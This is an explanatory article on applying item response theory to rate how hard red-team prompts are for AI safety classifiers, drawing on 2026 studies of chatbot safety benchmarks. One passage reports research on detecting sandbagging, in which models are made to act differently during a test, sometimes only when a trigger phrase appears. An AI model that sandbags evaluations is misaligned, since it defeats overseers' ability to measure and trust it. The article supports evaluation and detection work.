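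Ability in this sense partly measures how readily a guard flags anything. A guard that calls every text unsafe would catch every harmful prompt and get an infinite ability estimate. Stanford AIMS Lab similarly warns about chatbots that refuse every sensitive question, and recommends including harmless items in the test. For classifiers, setting each one's threshold to give the same false-positive rate before fitting the model removes most of this problem.

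### Discrimination

The two-parameter model adds a second number for each prompt:

P(classifier *k* flags prompt *i*) = σ(aᵢ(θₖ − bᵢ))

The new number, aᵢ, is the prompt's discrimination. It controls how steeply the chance of a catch rises with ability. For a classifier with an ability of 1:

| Discrimination | Prompt of difficulty 0 | Prompt of difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
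| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives an item with a discrimination of about 2.45 as an example of a steep curve. Moving from half a unit below that item's difficulty to half a unit above it raises the chance of success from 0.23 to 0.77. With a discrimination of 1, the same move raises it only from 0.38 to 0.62. (Some researchers multiply a by a constant of 1.702, so discriminations from different studies aren't always on the same scale.)

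Discrimination separates prompts that a miss rate treats as equal. Here are two prompts that half the invented panel misses:

| Prompt | Ability −1.5 | Ability −0.5 | Ability 0.5 | Ability 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | miss | miss | catch | catch |
| Q | catch | catch | miss | miss |

P and Q both have a miss rate of 0.5 and a Rasch difficulty of 0. But the Rasch model gives P's pattern of verdicts a probability of 0.26 and Q's a probability of 0.005, about 55 times lower. The two-parameter model can fit Q as well as P by giving Q a negative discrimination. With a = −1, Q's verdicts also have a probability of 0.26.

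A negative discrimination means that stronger classifiers are more likely to miss the prompt, which is a warning sign. The prompt may be harmless, in which case the stronger classifiers were right to pass it. Evaluators use negative discrimination to look for such bad labels. The stronger classifiers may also follow a different policy or share a blind spot. Or a single ability may not describe the panel well, as with Karne's four classifiers, whose ranking changed with the wording of the requests. In a small panel, the pattern may also be due to chance. If four classifiers' verdicts had nothing to do with ability, one in six prompts with two misses would look like Q.

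Many IRT analyses can't show this warning because they allow only positive discriminations. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) imposes this restriction when analysing safety benchmarks for chatbots. Q would then get a discrimination near zero, the closest permitted value. To find such prompts, an evaluator can look for very flat curves or fit the model once without the restriction.

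A flat curve also makes the difficulty parameter misleading as a rating. A prompt with a = 0.2 and b = 2.03 has a higher difficulty parameter than one with a = 2 and b = 1, but a classifier of average ability (θ = 0) misses the first 60% of the time and the second 88% of the time. For ranking prompts by how often guards would miss them, each prompt's expected miss rate over the panel, computed from its fitted curve, is safer to use than b.

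### Fitting the model

An IRT scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In the two-parameter model, doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving the discriminations also leaves them unchanged. Researchers usually fix the scale by setting the mean of the abilities to 0 and their standard deviation to 1. A difficulty of 2 is then two standard deviations above the panel's mean ability, and the same prompt would have a lower difficulty in a stronger panel. For this reason, Lalor and colleagues compared only the rankings of difficulties estimated from people and from machines.

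The most common fitting method is marginal maximum likelihood. For classifier *k*, let Lₖ(θ) be the probability of all its verdicts if its ability were θ, which is the product of the model's probabilities for each catch and each miss. The method finds the difficulties and discriminations that maximise

∏ₖ ∫ Lₖ(θ) φ(θ) dθ

where φ is the standard normal density. The integral averages over every ability the classifier might have, so the method doesn't need a separate unknown for each classifier. In practice a program starts with rough curves for the prompts and works out how plausible each ability is for each classifier. It then refits the curves using those plausibilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. Once the curves are fixed, it estimates the abilities.

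Multiplying the probabilities assumes that a classifier's verdicts are independent once its ability is known. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* points out that this assumption can fail even for models with no memory from one question to the next. If a red-team set contains ten paraphrases of one request, a guard that misses one of them will probably miss several others, whatever its overall ability.

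Another problem is that no finite difficulty fits best when every classifier misses a prompt. In the invented panel, the probability that all four classifiers miss a prompt is 0.46 if its difficulty is 2, 0.88 if it is 4 and 0.98 if it is 6, and it keeps rising towards 1 as difficulty increases. Similarly, the best-fitting difficulty for a prompt that every classifier catches is minus infinity.

The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption about which difficulties are plausible before seeing the verdicts. It pulls estimates towards the middle, much as the imaginary misses and catches did in the beta-binomial model. But with four classifiers the prior largely determines the answer. These are the difficulties it would give to a prompt that all four miss, with a normal prior centred on 0:

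| Variance of the prior | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 |

Lalor and colleagues got very similar results with a prior whose variance was 1,000 and one whose centre and spread came from the data. The prior mattered much less for them because they had far more test-takers.

Before fitting, Truong and colleagues dropped questions that every test-taker answered alike, as did Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. This makes sense for comparing models, because such items don't distinguish between them. But it also removes the prompts that every classifier missed, which are the ones an evaluator looking for the hardest prompts most wants to find.

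The estimate of discrimination can also grow without limit. Every classifier that catches prompt P is stronger than every classifier that misses it, so a steeper curve always fits better. Such clean splits are common in small panels. For a prompt with a true discrimination of 1 and difficulty of 0, the invented panel would split cleanly 57% of the time. All four classifiers would agree another 7% of the time, which would make the estimated difficulty infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a log-normal prior on discrimination, which discourages extreme values and rules out negative ones.

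### Standard errors and Fisher information

IRT also gives each estimate a standard error, which comes from the Fisher information, a measure of how much a verdict reveals about an unknown number. For a classifier's ability, the information from one prompt is

Iᵢ(θ) = aᵢ² P(1 − P)

where P is the chance that the classifier flags it. P(1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5, so a prompt reveals most about classifiers whose ability is close to its difficulty.

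| Gap between ability and difficulty | Information if a = 1 | Information if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

A sharply discriminating prompt gives much more information near its own difficulty than a less discriminating one, but slightly less two units away. Information from separate prompts adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. Twenty-five prompts in the top row would give a standard error of 0.4 if a = 1 and 0.2 if a = 2.

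Evaluators use this in adaptive testing, where a program picks the most informative remaining prompt after each answer. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 test-takers and found that adaptive testing needed 50% fewer questions on average than random selection to reach their target reliability. That saving is close to a best case, because they simulated the test-takers from sampled abilities. A large question bank also mattered. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, 31 questions were enough when the program could choose from 4,985, but not from only 50.

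The same reasoning applies to rating prompts. A classifier reveals most about a prompt's difficulty when its own ability is close to it, so a panel made up only of strong guards can't say much about how the easy prompts compare. In the Rasch model, the information about a prompt's difficulty is the sum of P(1 − P) over the panel. For a prompt of difficulty 0, and panels with the same spread of abilities as the invented one, this gives:

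| Classifiers in the panel | Standard error of the difficulty | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.14 | ±2.24 |
| 20 | 0.51 | ±1.00 |
| 100 | 0.23 | ±0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | ±0.14 |

These figures treat the abilities as known, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. With four classifiers, the interval corresponds to an expected miss rate between 0.14 and 0.86. The Wilson interval for two misses out of four is almost the same, 0.15 to 0.85, so with only four verdicts IRT adds little to a simple count.

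### Why twenty classifiers are few

Discrimination is hard to estimate even with twenty classifiers. For a prompt whose true discrimination is 1, the standard error is about 0.5, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 2. With an interval that wide, the evaluator could barely tell whether stronger classifiers do better on the prompt.

Human tests usually have hundreds or thousands of test-takers and, as Lalor and colleagues note, at most about 100 questions. Evaluations of safety classifiers instead have few classifiers and many prompts. With 12 guards and 1,000 prompts, for example, the two-parameter model has to estimate each prompt's difficulty and discrimination from only 12 verdicts. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found only moderate agreement on the discrimination of maths problems even between two groups of 51 models, with an average rank correlation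 of 0.61.

Truong and colleagues had data from 183 language models, though not every model answered every question. Adding a discrimination parameter didn't improve their predictions, and neither did adding a third parameter for lucky guesses. They suspect they had too few test-takers, and they kept the Rasch model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues and Spagliardi and colleagues chose the two-parameter model because safety items differ so much in discrimination, but they had dozens of models or more for nearly every benchmark. With a panel of five to twenty guards, the data probably can't support anything more complex than the Rasch model, which ranks prompts the same way as the miss rate if every guard has judged every prompt.

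Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that running the same guards again doesn't add test-takers. Where possible, they replace right-or-wrong answers with the probability that a model assigned to the right answer. In their simulations, adding models scored by probability improved the item estimates more efficiently than adding models scored only as right or wrong. However, they generated the probabilities with less variance than the right-or-wrong answers, so part of the gain comes from how they set up the simulations.

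For guards, the equivalent would be to use the score for "unsafe" instead of the verdict. The method assumes that scores and verdicts have the same average for a given guard and prompt. Classifier E in the earlier invented panel would break that assumption. It needed a threshold of 0.05 to flag 1% of benign prompts, so its scores would make it look far weaker than its verdicts do.

### Artificial crowds

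Lalor and colleagues built a large panel by training 1,000 small neural networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and 1,000 more to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They trained each network on a random part of the training data and deliberately replaced some of the labels with wrong ones. Networks trained on more and cleaner data did better, which produced the wide range of abilities that IRT needs.

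The researchers then compared the resulting difficulties with those from 1,000 crowd workers who had labelled a sample of the same items. The rank correlations were 0.41 for sentence inference and 0.33 for film reviews, rising to 0.50 and 0.39 with a more complex network. When the researchers split the crowd workers into two halves, the halves agreed at 0.99 on both tasks. Noise in the human difficulties therefore can't explain the weak correlations, which show that different items were hard for people and for these networks.

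The same could happen with an artificial crowd of safety classifiers. An evaluator could train 1,000 small classifiers on random parts of a safety dataset and get ratings with very small standard errors. But the ratings would describe only classifiers with one design, one training source and one policy, so they wouldn't show whether the prompts that are hard for Llama Guard differ from those that are hard for WildGuard. The evaluator would also need correct harm labels to train the classifiers and mark their answers.

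Existing models offer more variety. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) fits a Rasch model to answers from a large number of existing language models. For harmful prompts, an evaluator could ask general-purpose models to act as classifiers, as Kabir and colleagues did with six. That would change the population of classifiers, since a general-purpose model following a written instruction may make different mistakes from a dedicated guard.

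### Predicting difficulty from the text

All these methods need verdicts on every prompt they rate. Truong and colleagues tried to predict the difficulty parameter from a question's text, which they call amortized calibration. Their data, from Stanford's public collection of language-model evaluations, HELM, covered 78,712 questions in 22 datasets, including safety ones. The answers came from 183 language models, not from safety classifiers.

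They first fitted an ordinary Rasch model and hid 20% of the answers to test it. With one ability for each language model, the average AUC was 0.85 on the answers used for fitting and 0.83 on the hidden ones. With a separate ability for each dataset, the averages were 0.89 and 0.87.

They then turned each question into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct computes from the text. Instead of fitting a separate difficulty parameter for each question, they modeled difficulty as a weighted sum of those numbers and estimated the weights from the answers. They fitted one set of weights for each dataset and another for all the datasets together. They could then estimate a new question's difficulty from its embedding alone, without running any of the 183 models on it.

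Truong and colleagues report that this worked about as well as ordinary calibration, including on held-out questions. They judged it by AUC and by how well the estimated abilities matched average scores on the full datasets. Neither measure compares predicted and calibrated difficulties question by question, the comparison most useful to someone rating prompts. Ability estimates can be accurate even if many individual difficulties are wrong, because the errors average out over a long test.

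Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, looked more directly at the ranking of questions. They used 11 sets of questions from the same benchmark collection and a model that allows for several kinds of ability. For each language model, they measured the AUC, which is how well predictions from the text ranked the questions it would get right above those it would get wrong. The rankings were good when the training and test questions came from the same set, but when they came from different sets, the AUC was often close to 0.5, no better than guessing. These were 90th-percentile figures, so about nine in ten of the language models did no better.

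A predictor trained on one red-team set may therefore fail on another that uses different disguises. It would also have to respond to both wording and topic. If it had mainly learned which topics are hard, it would rate the indirect and blunt versions of Karne's requests nearly the same, although the guards missed the indirect ones far more often.

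## What have item response studies of safety benchmarks found?

Three studies from 2026 fit item response models to safety benchmarks. All three test chatbots rather than safety classifiers. A chatbot succeeds if it responds safely, usually by refusing, and a prompt is difficult if many chatbots respond unsafely. Most chatbots may refuse a request that most classifiers pass, or answer one that most classifiers flag, so these difficulty estimates can't replace the miss rates of a panel of classifiers.

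No published study appears to have fitted an item response theory (IRT) model to a panel of safety classifiers. The closest work concerns detectors of AI-written text. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) and *FIBER* (2026) treat the detectors as test-takers and the texts as items. Both model whether a detector was right, which requires labels for which texts a machine wrote. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies IRT to language models that grade short written answers.

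Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran 192 language models on eight benchmarks. Five contain harmful requests, and the other three cover truthfulness, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), and health questions whose harm depends on context. Spagliardi and colleagues analysed six benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models on each. Zhang and colleagues ran 315 prompts in ten languages ten times on each of 61 configurations of commercial models, collecting 1.9 million responses. The configurations come from only 16 base models, each run at up to four settings for output randomness.

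Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 "chat models", including one safety classifier, Llama Guard 4. It replies to a harmful request with a verdict instead of a refusal or an answer, so its scores on refusal benchmarks are weak evidence of how well it classifies.

### The prompts that every model fails

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues started with 5,255 prompts and kept 5,067. They dropped the 188 that were unanswered or on which every model got the same score. These include any prompts that every model failed, but the published totals don't show how many.

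With 192 models, a prompt has to be extremely hard or extremely easy to produce a unanimous result, but unanimous results are common in a small panel of guards. If five independent guards each have an 80% chance of missing a prompt, all five will miss it 33% of the time. Dropping unanimous prompts would delete a third of the prompts at that level of difficulty only because the panel is small. In ExpGuard's four-guard panel, it would also delete the 61% of test prompts that all four guards got right.

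### Ability scores and short tests

On all six benchmarks that Spagliardi and colleagues studied, the ability estimates ranked the models in almost the same order as their raw safety scores did (rank correlation ρ = 0.97 to 1.00). This agreement is reassuring about the fit, but the method nearly guarantees it, because the Rasch model would reproduce the raw-score ranking exactly and the two-parameter model departs from it only by giving some prompts more weight than others.

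Spagliardi and colleagues argue that IRT also separates models with similar scores near the top of the scale. On the Anthropic Red Team set, 67 of the 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread comes from the change of scale. Two of these models had raw scores of 0.957 and 0.999, which is already a difference between 43 unsafe responses per 1,000 and one. Converting those scores to log-odds, without using IRT, gives 3.1 and 6.9.

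Spagliardi and colleagues also tested whether a short test could rank models as the full benchmark does. For each benchmark, they set aside ten models, estimated the prompts' parameters from the other models, and used a program to choose prompts adaptively for the ten. They then compared the short test's ranking with the full benchmark's. The table gives the number of prompts at which the adaptive test first reached a rank correlation of 0.90, and how well the same number of random prompts reproduced the full ranking. The adaptive test never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so the table gives the results from where the researchers stopped.

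| Benchmark | Models | Prompts in full | Prompts in short test | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

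Six prompts out of 5,694 is a saving of 99.9%. (An earlier summary by Spagliardi and colleagues put it at 99.7%, or about 17 prompts.)

HarmBench and SafetyBench are the exceptions. On HarmBench, 17 random prompts did slightly better than 17 chosen ones. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that any method can easily shorten this benchmark because the models vary little on it. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who used more models and 296 of the prompts, did find a benefit from choosing prompts adaptively. With about ten adaptive prompts, they estimated scores on HarmBench and two other benchmarks with 18 to 34% less error than with ten random ones. The advantage shrank as the tests got longer, and at 50 prompts random selection did as well or better on five of their eight benchmarks.

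The failure on SafetyBench is worse, because random selection needed only about 556 prompts to reach 0.90. One likely cause is that, with ten of the 29 models set aside, only 19 were left to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of 11,435 prompts. A program that selects the most discriminating prompts from such a large pool will pick many whose estimated discrimination is high only by chance.

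Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They split their models at random into two halves, fitted each half separately, and took the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, those prompts kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding priors raised these figures to 68% and 76%, but some of that improvement is automatic, since a prior pulls the estimates from both halves towards the same value. Each half had up to 96 models, compared with 18 guards in *TRACE*, so discriminations estimated from a guard panel would probably be even less stable.

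Luck can't fully explain the SafetyBench result, because WMDP also had only 19 models for fitting, and adaptive selection narrowly beat random selection there. Selecting prompts unevenly across difficulty levels probably contributed. A fixed set of prompts chosen for their information also scored 0.82 on SafetyBench, but it scored 0.91 when Spagliardi and colleagues spread the selection evenly across four difficulty bands.

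Even with about 170 models, whether to estimate discrimination depends on the statistical criterion used. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discriminations on all eight benchmarks, but BIC, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, favoured the equal-discrimination Rasch model on seven. They attributed BIC's result to the size of its penalty and kept the two-parameter model.

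Spagliardi and colleagues warn that the parameters depend on the group of models they evaluated and are not intrinsic to the prompts. For example, on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of biology relevant to bioweapons, they count a wrong answer as safe, so a question is "difficult" if most models answer it correctly. As models get better at biology, the same questions will become more difficult. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise say that new models and settings need their own calibration.

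### Hard prompts and hard languages

A model may respond unsafely to a Swahili prompt because the request is hard in any language, because models are less safe in Swahili generally, or because something about this request goes wrong in Swahili. Zhang and colleagues separate these explanations by splitting difficulty into three parts. For prompt *i* in language L, the total difficulty is

βᵢ + γ_L + τᵢ_L

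Here βᵢ is the difficulty of prompt i in English, γ_L is the difficulty that language L adds to every prompt, and τᵢ_L is the extra difficulty specific to prompt i in language L. Each model also has an ability θ and an adjustment δ for how much safer or less safe it is in each language. In English, γ, τ and δ are all zero.

Suppose a prompt has a hardness of −1 in English. Swahili adds 0.3 to the hardness of every prompt, and this prompt has an additional gap of 1.2 in Swahili. With a discrimination of 1, a model whose ability is 1 in both languages responds safely with probability σ(2) = 0.88 in English and σ(0.5) = 0.62 in Swahili. The general language effect alone would have lowered the probability only to 0.85, so most of the drop comes from this prompt's gap.

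The responses alone don't determine how to divide difficulty between γ and τ, because subtracting 0.3 from the Swahili effect and adding 0.3 to every Swahili gap leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 "anchor" prompts that behaved most similarly across languages and held their gaps very close to zero. For the other prompts, they used a prior that shrinks most gaps towards zero but lets a few stay large.

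Choosing the anchors is error-prone. Zhang and colleagues tested this step on simulated data in which half the prompts had real gaps. With a realistic mix of positive and negative gaps, 27% of the chosen anchors should not have been anchors. When all the gaps were positive, the error rate was 60%, worse than choosing at random. If half of a set of prompts became harder in translation and none became easier, the method would wrongly attribute part of that change to a general language effect.

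When Zhang and colleagues split the data in half, the prompt hardness estimates were very stable (a correlation of 0.985) and the gaps slightly less so (0.904). The gaps were more sensitive to the choice of English as the reference language. When the researchers refitted the model with other reference languages, the lists of the 100 largest gaps overlapped on average by the equivalent of about 55 entries.

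Some of the largest gaps come from translation errors. One request, for how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm, accounts for seven of the 15 largest. Its Bengali translation is a request for how to warm the car up. Native speakers found six severe mistranslations among the 50 largest gaps in the three languages they checked, compared with about two expected by chance. Across the whole dataset, though, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the gaps. Annotators thought that 12 of 30 well-translated prompts with extreme gaps involved ideas or framing that didn't carry over to the other culture.

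No language was hardest for every model. Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave more unsafe responses in English than in any other language, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok. The Grok models failed on 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. θ describes a model's safety in English, so it agrees less closely with the overall failure rate (rank correlation 0.81) than ability did in the benchmarks above.

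Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the item response model could predict responses it had not seen, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A simple lookup predicts each response from how often other models responded safely to the same prompt in the same language.

| Held-out data | Full model | Model without τ | Simple lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 20% of responses | 0.940 | 0.888 | 0.896 |
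| A whole language | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| A whole model family | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.863 |

The 0.940 is probably too high, because when the held-out responses are chosen at random, the training data still contain near-copies of most of them, from the same base model at another setting. Estimated abilities differed by only 0.044 on average between two settings of one base model, compared with 0.465 between different base models with similar failure rates.

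The score of 0.875 for an unseen language shows that prompt hardness carries over between languages, but not that IRT captures it better than a plain average would. The lookup scores 0.500 because it has no data for that language. A fairer baseline would be each prompt's average failure rate in the other nine languages, which was not among the seven predictors Zhang and colleagues compared.

The bottom row tests whether ratings from one set of developers' models predict the failures of another set's models, which is the closest to what an evaluator of guards would want to know. The simple lookup scores higher than IRT on this test, 0.863 to 0.834. IRT needs some responses from a new model family to place it on the ability scale, and this test provides none.

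### One trait or several

All of these difficulty scales assume that safety is a single trait, at least within a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues tested this with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could explain the correlations in the data. On their main dataset, MultiJail, the largest factor was 7.37 times as strong as the next, well above the usual cut-off of 3. They conclude that models refuse different kinds of harm through a largely shared mechanism. On a second dataset, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

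Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, by contrast, found that safety benchmarks measure more than one trait. They estimated each model's ability on each of eight benchmarks, then analysed how those abilities correlated across the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

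| Factor | Benchmark | Content | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | harmful requests | language model |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | harmful requests | fine-tuned language model |
| Refusal strictness | AHB | harmful requests | language model |
| Refusal strictness (reversed) | OR-Bench-Hard | over-refusal | language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | truthfulness | text-similarity model |
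| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | harmful requests | classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | harmful requests | matching set phrases |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | health questions | matching set phrases |

Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Ability on HarmBench correlated strongly with ability on SORRY-Bench (0.89), but both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, whose prompts should be answered. Averaging the three benchmarks therefore cancels out part of what they measure. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging, the correlation between a 25-prompt test and the full average rose from 0.79 to 0.96.

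Much of the disagreement comes from what each group tested. Zhang and colleagues used sets intended to contain only harmful requests, with one language model as the judge, so a trade-off with over-refusal could not appear as a separate factor. Their sample is also less varied than it looks, because it consists of 16 base models at several settings, which is too few to reveal many independent traits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included truthfulness and over-refusal, which are unlikely to be the same trait as refusing harmful requests.

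If refusing harmful requests were one trait, the five benchmarks of such requests should fall under one factor, but they are spread over all three. The factors may instead reflect the scoring methods. In the table, every benchmark under refusal strictness was scored by language models, and both benchmarks under contextual harm, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, were scored by phrase matching. A phrase matcher will miss unusually worded refusals on either benchmark, which could make a model's scores on the two rise and fall together. One test would be to rescore AdvBench with a language model and check whether it then falls under the same factor as HarmBench.

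The number of factors is uncertain too. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted models with several abilities directly to the individual prompts, the model with two had the best BIC. They regard "at least two" as the robust conclusion and use the third factor to describe additional structure.

For guards, the traits may have more to do with wording than with topic. Karne's four guards, for example, ranked differently depending on the wording of the same requests. Here is an extreme, invented case. Guard A has an ability of 1 on plain wording and −1 on disguised wording, and guard B has the reverse. The prompts have a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2 on the ability they test. The chances of a catch are then:

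| | Plain prompt | Disguised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Guard B | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Both prompts have an expected miss rate of 0.5, which is the correct average for this panel. But a model with only one ability would rate the two guards as equally strong and the two prompts as equally hard, so it would incorrectly predict a 50% chance of a catch for all four guard-prompt pairs. When there are several traits, a single scale can still describe how often a panel misses each prompt, but it can't give an order of difficulty that holds for every guard.

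Some item response models measure several abilities instead of one, but a review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), found that researchers had made little use of them for language models. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* applies such a model to text detectors. Each text has a discrimination and a difficulty for every ability, and a weighted sum of the difficulties gives an overall figure. Different sets of difficulties can fit the data equally well. With a small panel of guards, calculating separate miss rates for plain and disguised prompts would be more practical.

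### What carries over to classifiers

The difficulty values themselves don't carry over, and neither do the three factors, because they describe how chatbots answer. Some of the methods do.

Zhang and colleagues' way of splitting up difficulty would suit any set of prompts that exists in matched versions. With Karne's requests, β could be the difficulty of the blunt version, γ the average effect of indirect wording, and τ the extra effect of indirect wording on a particular request. The average effect would be large, since the rise in the miss rate from 8% to 58% is about 2.8 in log-odds. The gap between the two versions of any one request would be much less certain, because it would depend on four guards' verdicts.

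Comparisons between groups of prompts are hard to interpret without matched versions. In *TRACE*, 17 of the 18 guards had higher F1 scores on Chinese prompts than on English ones. Unless the two groups contain the same requests in translation, the English prompts may have been harder. A guard-specific adjustment like δ would also be useful, because writing Bangla in Latin letters made prompts harder for two of Kabir and colleagues' guards and slightly easier for Llama Guard 3.

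Guards differ in strictness, much as models differ in how readily they refuse. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 and 4 correctly classified about 94.8% and 93.2% of harmless prompts that seem harmful, but did less well on benchmarks that mix harmful and harmless text. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard did better on the mixed benchmarks but raised more false alarms. LLaDA-Guard had the best overall F1 score and raised fewer false alarms than WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, so a higher F1 score doesn't always come with more false alarms.

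Matching the guards' false-positive rates removes much of this difference, but chatbots have no threshold to match, so strictness remains part of their ability estimates. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) assumes no answer key, so it interprets the Rasch ability of human annotators as a tendency to apply the hate label. *Face Identification Proficiency Test Designed Using Item Response Theory* (2021) warns that differences in this kind of bias invalidate comparisons of item difficulty between groups of people.

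Classifiers are easier to score than chatbots because each verdict only has to be compared with a correct harm label. Chatbot studies need a judge to decide whether each answer was safe, and the judge adds noise. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from the same models again, the scores changed on a median of 2.8% of prompts in Do-Not-Answer but 25% in TruthfulQA, whose scoring method is sensitive to small changes in wording.

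IRT can also identify a guard whose misses don't follow the usual pattern. A person-fit statistic measures how surprising a test-taker's responses are given its ability, for example when it fails easy items and passes hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used it to look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately changes its behaviour during a test. They instructed models to be more cautious, either throughout the test or only on some prompts. At a 10% false-positive rate, the statistic flagged 90% of runs in which a model was more cautious only on its weakest category of harm, and 97% of runs in which a phrase triggered the caution. It flagged only 35% of runs in which the model was more cautious throughout, because such a model looks like an ordinary model with higher ability.

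Person-fit could detect a pattern like Qwen Guard's 70 misses on StrongREJECT, all on prompts that four other leading guards caught. An evaluator could then check whether those misses were distorting the panel's difficulty ratings. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set their cut-off from the results of 171 models, and the most unusual 10% of an 18-guard panel is fewer than two guards.

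## Does a shared miss show a hard prompt or similar classifiers?

When six of eight classifiers miss a prompt, the prompt may be hard to detect, or the six may be closely related and in effect repeating the same mistake. The miss rate is 0.75 either way, and the Rasch model assigns the prompt the same difficulty.

### Unrelated classifiers also share misses

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how often separately written programs fail on the same input. Their reasoning also applies to classifiers, where the difficulty *d*(*x*) is the chance that a randomly chosen classifier misses prompt *x*.

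Suppose an evaluator draws two classifiers independently from the population. Each misses prompt *x* with probability *d*(*x*), so both miss it with probability *d*(*x*)². Averaging over the prompts gives

P(both miss) = E[*d*(*x*)²] = (E[*d*(*x*)])² + Var(*d*(*x*))

The second step follows from the definition of variance. The squared mean is the product of the two classifiers' average miss rates. The variance is positive whenever some prompts are harder than others, so even independently built classifiers share more misses than this product predicts.

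If two classifiers each have a miss probability of 0.1 on half the prompts in a set and 0.5 on the other half, each has an average miss probability of 0.3. Multiplying 0.3 by 0.3 predicts that both will miss 9% of the prompts, but the true figure is (0.01 + 0.25)/2, or 13%. The extra four points equal the variance in miss probability across prompts, and they arise even if the classifiers' errors on each prompt are independent.

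A miss is evidence that the prompt is hard. A random prompt has a 1 in 2 chance of coming from the hard half, but after one classifier misses it, that chance is 5 in 6. The chance that the next classifier also misses it therefore rises from 30% to 43%.

Five independent classifiers all miss the same 1.6% of the prompts, over six times the 0.24% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates. More than 99.9% of these shared misses come from the hard half. So if the classifiers really are independent draws, a shared miss is very good evidence that the prompt is hard.

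Eckhardt and Lee proved that programs fail independently only if practically every input is equally difficult, however low the failure rate. In one hypothetical population of programs, 99% of inputs caused no failures and the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five programs would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs. Because difficulty varies, the vote would need seventeen programs to fail that rarely.

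*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Redundancy still helped, and groups of three programs voting by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were less reliable than some single programs. The paper's theory describes averages over a population, so it can't be used to predict how much two particular guards' misses will overlap.

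### Classifiers built by different methods

Two classifiers built in different ways may find different prompts hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs built by different methods. Each method gets its own difficulty function, and for one classifier built by method A and another by method B,

P(both miss) = E[*d*_A] × E[*d*_B] + Cov(*d*_A, *d*_B)

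The covariance is positive if the prompts that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Suppose each method again has a miss probability of 0.1 on half the prompts and 0.5 on the other half:

| Which prompts are hard for B | Both miss |
|---|---|
| The same half as for A | 13% |
| A half unrelated to A's | 9% |
| The opposite half | 5% |

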